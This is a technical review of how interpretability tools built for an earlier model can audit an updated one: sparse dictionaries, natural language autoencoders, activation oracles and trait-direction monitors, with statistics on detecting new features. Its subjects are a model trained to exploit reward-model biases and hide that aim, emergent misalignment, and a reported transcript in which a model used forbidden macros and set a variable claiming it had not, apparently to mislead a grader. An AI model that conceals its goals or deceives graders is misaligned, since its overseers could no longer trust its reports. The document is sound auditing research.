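Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that, if the texts that most activate a latent are documents about the Oxford paper, the successful dictionary may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating training data. An auditor who has the data could search it directly, but one who doesn't have it, or doesn't know which part matters, can't count on having a dictionary that happens to have been trained on it.

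### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the motive without that data. Their natural language autoencoder rebuilds activations as a sparse autoencoder does, but from a piece of English text instead of a list of latent strengths. It has two parts, a verbalizer V that turns an activation x into an explanation z, and a reconstructor R that turns the explanation back into an activation. The loss is

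E‖x − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(x)

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, takes the explanation as input and applies a linear map plus a constant to its own activation at the last token.

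Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tune both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text snippets. They then train the two together, the reconstructor by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward rises as the reconstruction error falls, and it is penalized for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. The researchers credit the initial fine-tuning and the penalty with keeping it readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

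The explained variance starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and ends at 0.6 to 0.8. The final fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore 0.2 to 0.4, so these autoencoders don't reconstruct activations unusually well. Their advantage over a dictionary, which is limited to its latents, is that a verbalizer can describe anything it has words for.

For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder of this kind and a new sparse dictionary at the same layer, just before the middle of the model. They trained both only on generic text, with none of the synthetic documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. It questioned the flawed model, used the tools each condition allowed, and submitted a report. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a fixed rubric, which two of the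 researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the text-writing tool and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool on the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

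The new dictionary did not reliably raise the win rate in any condition. Agents that used it reported latents for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects those biases. The chocolate latent is a weak clue, since generic text contains many recipes and a dictionary for a normal model might have the same latent.

Agents that could search all the training data did better with the text-writing tool than without it. But agents that could search only the pretraining corpus did better than those that could search everything, and the tool did not help them. They soon searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents, while agents with the full data assumed that the problem came from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and spent most of their effort there.

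### What the comparison isolates

The two dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues differ in their training text, so these results do not establish that an old dictionary fails on a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the dictionary in the original auditing game was trained on the flawed model's own activations, so the successful kind of dictionary was probably up to date in both its training text and the model it was trained on. The description of the dictionary that failed gives its training text but not the model whose activations it was trained on.

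Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't explicitly say which version of the model they used to train their own dictionary. It was probably the flawed model, because they trained both tools to audit that model. If so, the dictionary was not stale, but it still had no latent for the motive. Generic text would rarely or never have activated the relevant feature.

So the failure is not only due to staleness, and retraining the dictionary on generic text after every update would not fix it. A dictionary built before the update has the same problem with its training text, and its activations also come from a model that had never read about the Oxford paper. Such a dictionary would probably do no better, but none of these audits tried one.

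A cleaner experiment would train four dictionaries of the same size, one for each combination of model (original or flawed) and training text (with or without the synthetic documents). The dictionary trained on the original model with the documents would be particularly informative. A model can represent the topic of a document it is reading without having been trained on it, so this dictionary might have a latent for reward-model biases before any update to the model. If that latent also fired when the flawed model acted on a bias, auditors could prepare old dictionaries for new behaviours by adding text about the behaviours they fear to the dictionaries' training data.

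The text-writing tool is an even poorer test of reuse. Its two parts started as copies of the flawed model, so their weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their result as showing that training drew out the flawed model's latent knowledge. When an explanation mentions the Oxford paper, the information may have come from the activation, the verbalizer's own weights, or both. The source doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the problem. But the win rate is little evidence of how well a verbalizer copied from the original model would do, since its weights would contain nothing about the paper.

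An older autoencoder may still work on an updated model. In an appendix, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model. Those for Anthropic's production models usually start from early post-training snapshots, but they also appear to work on the pretrained model and on other branches. The researchers say they did not study this carefully, and they give no figures.

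### Invented details and the choice of layer

Unlike dictionaries, natural language autoencoders produce explanations that often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

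An auditor wants to know what the model is planning or suspects, but a verbalizer's claims about this can't be checked by reading the text, as its claims about the text can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any one claim. A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred. A linear probe is much less able to do that.

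The choice of layer is a more serious limitation for this audit. The researchers picked a layer just before the middle because earlier work on the same flawed model had found a reward-bias feature there. When they trained the tool two-thirds of the way through the model instead, its explanations often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is the same failure as the dictionary's. They also used the two-thirds point for the autoencoders they trained on Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to evaluate the method. An auditor facing an unknown goal has no earlier study to suggest the right layer, so 12% to 15% probably overstates how often a single audit would succeed.

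Compute limits how many layers an auditor can try. Training one of these autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, after the initial fine-tuning. Reading a single activation then requires generating hundreds of tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

The method also found behaviour similar to the grader exploit described earlier. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros, but the model used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had not. Its written output didn't discuss this, but the explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. This is a strong lead but not a confirmed finding, because there is no independent record of what the model was computing.

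### An old dictionary on the Llama replica

Sheshadri and colleagues come closer to testing an old tool. They applied a published dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, without retraining it, to their flawed version of the model. The company Goodfire had built the dictionary from the original model's activations on a large set of chatbot conversations, so neither the synthetic documents nor the flawed model was used to make it.

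They ran the flawed model on the prompts from its own fine-tuning data, summed each latent's strength at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them, latent 30277, fired wherever the model acted on a bias. It was active when the model put a country's population in parentheses, wrote numbers with needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents where they named the Oxford study and where they described the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such unifying latent in a dictionary made for their audit.

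In the original model, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and to text about machine learning. So the old dictionary did respond to the new behaviour, but the latent's label no longer fits. An auditor who saw "technical content" among the strongest latents would have little reason to look further, especially as the model was adding numbers and statistics to its answers. The pattern of tokens on which the latent fires reveals the new behaviour, and the researchers could recognise that pattern because they knew the list of biases.

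The researchers say they ran no auditing game and don't know whether the latent would have helped anyone win one. They ranked latents by their strength in the flawed model alone. Comparing each latent's strength on identical text before and after training would have filtered out latents that are always strong. They also didn't test whether suppressing latent 30277 stops the model from acting on its biases. The latent may match a machine-learning feature that training put to a new use. Or training may have created a new direction that happens to overlap with this latent, in which case much of the signal is in the reconstruction error.

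Two informal follow-ups looked at how the replica conceals its aim. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* found a repeatable set of latents whose strength differs between answers that hide the aim and answers that admit it. The set mixed patterns that training had induced with existing language habits that had become stronger. *When are concealment features learned* traced four of these latents through the training stages and classed one as absent in the base model. "Absent" here refers to the difference in the latent's average strength between the two kinds of answer. The dictionary plainly had a latent that could express this difference once training had produced it.

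### Oracles trained before the update

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested reuse directly: they trained each oracle only on activations from the original chat model, then applied it to fine-tuned versions of that model without training the oracle further.

The oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question in plain English. After the second layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

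h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about a chat model's instructions, classify texts (as positive or negative, for example), and predict the words just before or after the place an activation came from. For Qwen3-8B, this took 10 processor-hours, little enough compute that an auditor could train a new oracle after each update.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. Methods that use only the model's outputs remain competitive. Having the model complete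 a sentence such as "The secret is", written as if by the user, did better than the oracle in one of the three secret-keeping tests.

The oracle's weights, unlike those of the verbalizer in the Anthropic audit, contained nothing about the secret. Its correct answers on the word game must therefore have come from information in the fine-tuned model's activations, which makes this better evidence that a tool can be reused across an update. However, the secrets were words like "gold", "moon" and "cloud", which the original model already represented. Fine-tuning only made them active in conversations where they would not normally come up, so the result doesn't show how well the oracle would recognise a concept the original model lacked.

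The oracle also needs to be asked the right question, and "What is the secret word?" presupposes that there is one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. Their oracles also made up confident answers, which are harder to spot than a verbalizer's made-up answers because the question suggests a plausible answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, without reading anything about the model's internal state. This can make an oracle look better than it is on questions that a reader of the transcript could answer, but it can't explain success on secrets that the text doesn't contain.

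In their last test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompt. The oracle could often name the area of the bad advice from a harmless prompt, about as well as an existing method that needs tuning for each case. Subtracting the original model's activations removes most of what the prompt contributes, but it requires the auditor to still have that model.

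### Misalignment built from old features

Training on one narrow kind of bad data can make a model behave badly in general. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving dangerous advice on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the best-known case in which a dictionary built for the older model detected behaviour learned in an update.

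In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary on activations from the base model underlying GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. They then applied it before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased. Several of the top latents represented personas. The most influential, a "toxic persona" latent, responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

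So the behaviour relied on features that the older model already had, and the old label was still informative. Pretraining text contains many villains, and a model needs some representation of them to predict what they say. The reward-bias model is different because the idea connecting its behaviours came from documents that Marks and colleagues had made up. Whether a dictionary catches a new behaviour seems to depend less on the dictionary's age than on whether ordinary text already contains the concept behind the behaviour.

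Like other comparisons of latents, the ranking leaves out whatever the update put in the reconstruction error. Some latent will also always come first, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour, and the steering experiments guard against this by showing that the top latents affect the behaviour. Fine-tuning on, say, medical text can also raise medical latents whether or not the advice is bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by also fine-tuning a reference model on harmless data from the same field, so that changes common to both models cancel. It keeps the 200 latents that rose most in each field as candidates and gives priority to those that recur across fields. People then select from these using the labels, so the method again depends on old labels.

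### Seven directions from before fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a much smaller tool for the same problem. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that express it and instructions that contradict it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction d. They never updated these directions. During fine-tuning, they ran each saved version (checkpoint) on 115 neutral prompts and computed how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

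change in trait = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · d

A regression model then used the seven changes to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%. The researchers fitted the regression on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were actually misaligned.

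| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse dictionary | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The dictionary, like the trait directions, came only from the original model's activations, so age can't explain why it missed 69 dangerous checkpoints and the directions missed 4. The dictionary was also a weak example. It had 256 latents for activations of about 4,000 numbers, far fewer than usual, and it trained for a few seconds on a small sample. Its 256 readings went into a regression with only 156 calibration checkpoints per model, which risks overfitting. The comparison shows that a few well-chosen old directions can beat a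 poor old dictionary, but not what a large dictionary would have missed.

The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9%. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations at least 65% as far as the harmful training did, so a large shift along the old directions does not by itself indicate harmful training. The regression still told the two apart in most cases, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

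This is strong support for reusing old directions, but the directions were the only old part of the monitor. Its regression was fitted to fine-tuned models with measured rates of misalignment, so it had already been trained on many examples of the failure it was meant to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice data and the extreme-sports data from the calibration set, the share of missed checkpoints rose to 68%. In three of the four models the monitor missed every one, because the calibration set had few or no dangerous examples left. The monitor also missed about 22% when they changed all of a model's weights instead of training a small adapter. It still ranked those checkpoints well, so the misses were due more to the old cut-off than to the directions.

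The monitor raised no alarms on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable. One likely reason is that it measures change from the starting model, so misalignment already present there counts as zero. A developer who resets the baseline with every release would have the same problem, since any behaviour the monitor misses in one version becomes part of the baseline for the next.

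## How to measure a rise in unexplained variance

The trait monitor worked only because Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it on misaligned models. An auditor without such models can try a simpler check that needs only the old dictionary and some text. The auditor runs the same text through both versions of the model and compares the dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on each. A new feature that no latent covers should raise the FVU, but the rise may be far too small to detect, and harmless changes can cause much larger rises.

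### What an average can detect

Suppose a new feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and on those tokens its energy is r times the average variance of an activation. If no latent picks up any of it, then

rise in FVU ≈ p·r

A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 with a relative energy of 0.04 adds 0.0000004 to the FVU, which would raise a baseline of 0.2 to 0.2000004.

Whether anyone could notice depends on how much the error varies between tokens. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

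n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·0.1² / (p·r)²

independent tokens from each version. The number grows with the inverse square of p:

| Tokens that carry the feature | Rise in FVU | Tokens needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000004 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00004 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0004 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0.004 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 400 |

Running the same text through both versions reduces the number of tokens needed, because a token that is hard to reconstruct in one version is usually hard in the other. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.99, the auditor would need a hundredth as many tokens, which is still 10 billion in the first row. Tokens from the same transcript aren't independent, which raises the number needed. With 500 tokens per transcript and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the 400 tokens in the last row become about 10,000, or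 about 20 transcripts.

The check needs few tokens on prompts that bring out the feature, but far too many on general text. An auditor can also test many kinds of prompt. With 1,000 domains and a stricter cut-off to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each domain needs about 1,200 independent tokens instead of 400. The hard part is making sure that at least one domain brings out the feature on a large share of its tokens. The updated model's own transcripts are a sensible place to start, especially those from its reinforcement learning, since whatever it learned during that training was probably active in them. Running the old version on the same transcripts keeps the comparison fair.

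### When one direction dominates the score

These numbers assume that FVU gives a fair picture of the whole activation, and in many models it doesn't. A few tokens, often including the first, have activations that are enormous along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of language models. It helps attention work, and has little to do with what the text is about. They call the variance outside it the content variance. If w is the dominant direction's share, the FVU splits exactly:

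FVU(total) = w·FVU(dominant) + (1 − w)·FVU(content)

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times the total FVU. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with 64 active latents per token on ten language models, and a similar set on DINOv2, an image model. Some of their results are below.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
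|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2-base | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 |

The language-model dictionaries were small, with four latents for every number in the activation, and were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Larger ones would presumably leave less content unexplained, but the same arithmetic would apply.

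The dominant direction dilutes any rise an auditor would see in total FVU. If an update raised the Qwen dictionary's content FVU from 0.33 to 0.38, a serious loss, total FVU would rise by only 0.00006.

The total FVU can also rise when the dictionary reproduces the content as well as before. Suppose the content FVU is 0.2 before and after an update, but the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 95% because the largest activations have shrunk a little. The total FVU then rises from 0.006 to 0.010, an increase of two-thirds. Errors on the oversized activations, like those in the early transfer tests on Mistral-7B, can also cause a rise.

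The auditor can correct for this without retraining the dictionary by removing the dominant direction from both the activations and the errors before computing the FVU. The auditor should find that direction separately for each version of the model. If the direction holds 97% of the variance and the update turns it by 5 degrees, removing the old direction from the new activations leaves some of the dominant component in place. That remainder is 0.7% of the total variance, about a quarter as much as the 3% that the content accounts for.

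Dropping the first token of each text is simpler but less reliable. It cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

How much this matters for a published dictionary depends on how its makers prepared the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale each activation before encoding it, and their content FVU was about 1.03 times the total FVU. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these dictionaries on the original scale, the ratio was 10.9. Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without extremely long activations. When those activations were included in scoring, the median ratio was about 99. Filtering out the longest 0.8% or so lowered it to about 1.03 in the layers tested. An auditor who skips the original preparation on an updated model can easily end up measuring the effect of skipping it.

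### Low error without the right features

Even after correcting for the dominant direction, a low error may not mean that the dictionary has the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones, also tested this on synthetic activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The dictionaries also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so they could have matched the true features exactly.

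When all the features were equally common, three of the four dictionary designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of those three had latents that closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the k largest strengths on each input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth design found 43% of the features, while the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

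A dictionary that depends less on the true features is also less sensitive to a new one, which is a problem for the audit. In the first setting, the three failing designs already reconstruct two-thirds of the variance from features they don't have. For these designs, a new feature drawn at random would be no different from the other 3,200, so they would presumably reconstruct it about as well, and the FVU would stay near 0.33.

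The effect should be weaker in a full-sized model. With 4,096 dimensions instead of 100, random directions overlap much less, and by the earlier calculation the best latent recovers less than half a percent of an unrelated feature. Still, dictionaries for real activations can explain much of the variance even with poor directions. In the same study, partly random dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones.

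### Rises that mean nothing

Ordinary drift is the most likely cause of a rise in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). When an update rotates a feature by an angle θ, a latent that still points in the old direction recovers cos²θ of the feature's energy, and the remaining sin²θ becomes error unless other latents capture it. If the feature supplies 10% of the variance and rotates by 20 degrees, the FVU rises by about 0.012. This is about 30,000 times what the rare feature adds, so more data wouldn't help an auditor tell the two apart.

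Changes in the length of activations can also raise unexplained variance. If an update shortens every activation by 10% without changing its direction, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 that used to receive an input of 0.55 now receives 0.495 and doesn't fire. Everything it used to reconstruct then becomes part of the error. The model has learned nothing new, and may behave exactly as before if later layers rescale their input, as they do in most transformers.

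Longer activations can also hide a real rise in unexplained variance, because the FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations. Suppose the old error is 0.2 and the old variance is 1. The update adds a feature that the dictionary misses, which adds 0.02 to both the error and the variance. It also strengthens some well-reconstructed features, which adds another 0.1 to the variance. The FVU then falls from 0.2 to 0.22/1.12, or 0.196, even though the error has grown. Dividing both errors by the old variance instead shows the rise from 0.2 to 0.22.

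An auditor can't reliably measure what has changed by training a new dictionary on each version and counting the latents that don't match, because about 30% of the latents can look new when practically nothing has changed. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a study of how to compress stored activations, retrained a dictionary for GPT-2 after changing one stored value in a million by the smallest step that the number format allows. Only 70.5% of the original features reappeared.

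### Errors by token and by domain

It is better to start by keeping the error for every token. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its dictionary measures along with the mean. That is good practice, but a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 hardly moves even the 99th percentile. To find it, an auditor has to read the few tokens with the largest errors.

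Upper quantiles catch a rare feature only when its energy is high enough to put its tokens in that handful. With r = 0.04, the expected error on those tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.24, less than half a standard deviation, so they are hard to tell apart from the others. With r = 0.5, the expected error is 0.7, five standard deviations above the baseline. A million tokens would then include about ten with the feature, roughly five of them above 0.7. If the errors followed a normal distribution, fewer than one ordinary token would be that high. Real errors probably have longer tails, so more ordinary tokens would need to be read and ruled out, but a person can read a few hundred tokens.

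Subtracting each token's expected error makes weaker features easier to see. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones, and their linear probes for the size of the error can be used to estimate the expected error. If such a probe explained 90% of the variance in this example, the remaining standard deviation would fall from 0.1 to 0.03, and the weak feature would stand out by 1.3 standard deviations instead of 0.4. An auditor could fit the probe on the old version and look for tokens where the updated version's error is larger than predicted, though drift would also make the predictions less accurate.

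The comparison also needs to account for each token's position in the text, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text for this reason. If the updated model writes longer transcripts than the old one, its average error may be higher simply because a larger share of its tokens come late in the text.

Breaking the error down by domain catches features that are concentrated in one kind of text. Because a change of text raises the error even when the model stays the same, the useful quantity is

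excess rise = (new − old, in this domain) − (new − old, in ordinary text)

The second bracket removes drift that affects all text equally, but not drift confined to the domain. Fine-tuning on code will probably change how the model represents code more than anything else, so a large excess rise on coding tasks could come from the model learning the grader exploit or just from it understanding Python better.

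### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Error measures treat all directions alike, but a model may depend heavily on some and ignore others. The early transfer tests therefore used splice tests, which put the reconstruction back into the model and measure the increase in prediction loss.

A dominant direction doesn't mask the splice cost the way it masks the total FVU. In tests by Delisle and Tan, Qwen 2.5 7B's total FVU was about 126 times lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but its splice cost was higher, at 0.115 nats per token against 0.089 (the nat is a unit of prediction loss). Training a dictionary with the dominant direction removed and adding that direction back afterwards cut Qwen's splice cost by 44%.

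If splicing a dictionary's reconstruction into a model makes its predictions much worse, that doesn't necessarily mean the reconstruction error contains something important. Tests on GPT-2 small in early 2024 seemed to suggest that it does. At each layer, a researcher replaced activations with either the dictionary's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, so the errors appeared to be systematically harmful.

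*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that most of the gap came from using purely random steps as the comparison. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a purely random step mostly goes in directions the model barely uses. Lee and Heimersheim instead took steps along the difference between two other activations, which were either real or randomly generated with realistic variances and correlations. These steps did about as much damage as the dictionary's errors at layer 6, although the match varied considerably between layers.

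For each version of the model, an auditor should measure how much the loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and compare that with the rise caused by a realistic change of the same size as the reconstruction error. If the dictionary's errors are much more harmful than such changes in the updated model, but weren't in the older one, they probably include something the updated model uses.

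Like the average error, the average increase in loss from splicing barely changes when the dictionary misses a rare feature. If losing the feature raised the loss by 2 nats on one token in 100,000, the average would rise by 0.00002 nats, too little to notice beside a normal increase of 0.1. The change on that single token would be easy to see, so the auditor should again read the tokens with the largest changes. Comparing the full set of next-token probabilities works better for this than comparing the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Even then, a splice test misses features that don't affect the next few tokens, such as a plan the model will act on much later.

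Splicing is most useful once an auditor has seen the suspicious behaviour. Suppose a model exploits its grader on some task, stops when the reconstruction replaces its activations, and starts again when the auditor adds the error back. The behaviour then depends on something in the error. Because almost any damage to the activations can disrupt a complicated plan, the auditor also has to show that a realistic change of the same size as the error doesn't stop the behaviour.

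### When predictions hold up and latents don't

Measuring how well a model predicts text, for example by its perplexity (lower is better), can't replace measuring the dictionary's latents. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran frozen dictionaries on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B after rounding the models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits. For each latent that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan computed the correlation between how strongly it fired before and after rounding on identical text. Latents with a correlation above 0.9 counted as surviving, and those below 0.5 counted as damaged.

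| Gemma 2 2B, weights rounded to | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived | Latents damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better than before, but nearly a fifth of the latents no longer closely tracked their old readings. The perplexity result is shaky because it depends on how the text was split. The unmodified model's perplexity was 459 when Duan cut the text into separate blocks and 46 when he used overlapping windows, and rounding to 6 bits improved perplexity under one method and worsened it under the other. The share of latents counted as surviving depends on the correlation cut-off, not on perplexity. On Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of latents had a correlation above 0.8, and 44% had one above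 0.95.

Rounding weights involves no training, so these changes show existing features becoming less precise rather than new features appearing. Latents with low peak activations were the most vulnerable. In Gemma rounded to 6 bits, 5% of the latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. An auditor who treated a drop in these correlations as a sign of new behaviour would raise a false alarm on every heavily rounded model.

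The results look inconsistent with the benchmark of frozen probes, in which Duan found that quantization to 8 or even 4 bits did almost no harm. One reason may be that the benchmark used more careful quantization methods than simple rounding. Also, a probe only has to separate two groups of prompts, while each latent has to match its original strength on every token. A latent with a weak signal is close to its threshold, so a small disturbance can switch it on or off.

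For generic disturbances, a dictionary may not be necessary. *How Small Can We Go?* also passed compressed activations through an unchanged dictionary and measured how well its readings were preserved. The distance between the original and compressed activations ranked the compression methods in nearly the same order as that measure did. An auditor should compute this distance first, and treat changes in latents as interesting only if they are larger than the distance would predict.

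### Looking for a direction in the residual

The measures so far keep only the size of each residual and discard its direction, which is especially useful for detecting a rare feature. In the running example, an error of 0.2 spread evenly over 4,096 directions puts about 0.00005 in each. The feature's energy of 0.04 lies along a single direction, where its amplitude is about 29 times that of the typical noise. An auditor who knew that direction could recognise the feature from a single token.

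The auditor needs only a few labelled examples to estimate the feature's direction. Averaging the residuals on ten tokens that carry the feature and subtracting the overall average gives a vector with a cosine of about 0.8 with the true direction. This is the simplest kind of probe on the residual. Like the earlier probes for hard-coded solutions and fine-tuning documents, it works only for properties that somebody has thought to label.

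Without labels, an auditor can look for directions along which the residual varies unusually much. The covariance matrix of the residuals contains the variance along every direction, and its leading eigenvector is the direction with the largest. A new feature adds a spike of variance along its own direction. But a finite sample of pure noise also has a leading direction, just by chance, so the spike has to be large enough to stand out from it. With d numbers per activation, n independent tokens and noise of equal variance in all directions, the condition is

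spike variance / noise variance > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the largest measured variance converges to the top of the range expected from noise and carries no information about the spike (*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, 2026). The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 samples of 500 numbers each, where the threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71. A spike of 1.5 times the noise is clearly visible there, but one of 0.5 times the noise is not.

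For the rare feature, the spike is p·r = 0.0000004 and the noise per direction is 0.2/4,096, or about 0.00005. The ratio is 0.0082, which gives

n = 4,096 / 0.0082² ≈ 60 million tokens

This is about 16,000 times fewer tokens than the average FVU needs, and a company that runs a large model can easily process that many. At exactly 60 million, the leading direction still gives no information about the feature's direction, because, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes, the two end up perpendicular at or below the threshold. With four times as many tokens, the cosine between them is about 0.87, which is high enough for an auditor to pull out and read the tokens that score highest along the leading direction.

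Real residuals are far from even, because the old version's features without a latent produce leading directions of their own. *Spiked sample covariance matrices with possibly multiple bulk components* (2017) covers noise whose variance differs between groups of directions, where the threshold depends on the whole pattern. The practical answer is to use the old version as the yardstick. The auditor computes the residual covariance C for both versions on the same kinds of text and examines

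C(old)^(−1/2) · C(new) · C(old)^(−1/2)

If nothing has changed, this matrix is close to the identity. A direction that has gained variance stands out according to the size of the gain relative to its earlier variance. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) mentions that such two-sample comparisons have a similar threshold. When the auditor uses n tokens from each version and n is much larger than d, the threshold is about √(2d/n), so the auditor needs roughly 120 million tokens from each.

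That figure depends strongly on the direction the update uses for the feature. The auditor would need a hundred times as many tokens if the old residual had ten times the average variance along that direction, but about 1.2 million would be enough if it had a tenth of the average. Covariance tests are therefore best at finding features in directions that the old version hardly used, and worst at finding those that overlap with what the dictionary was already missing.

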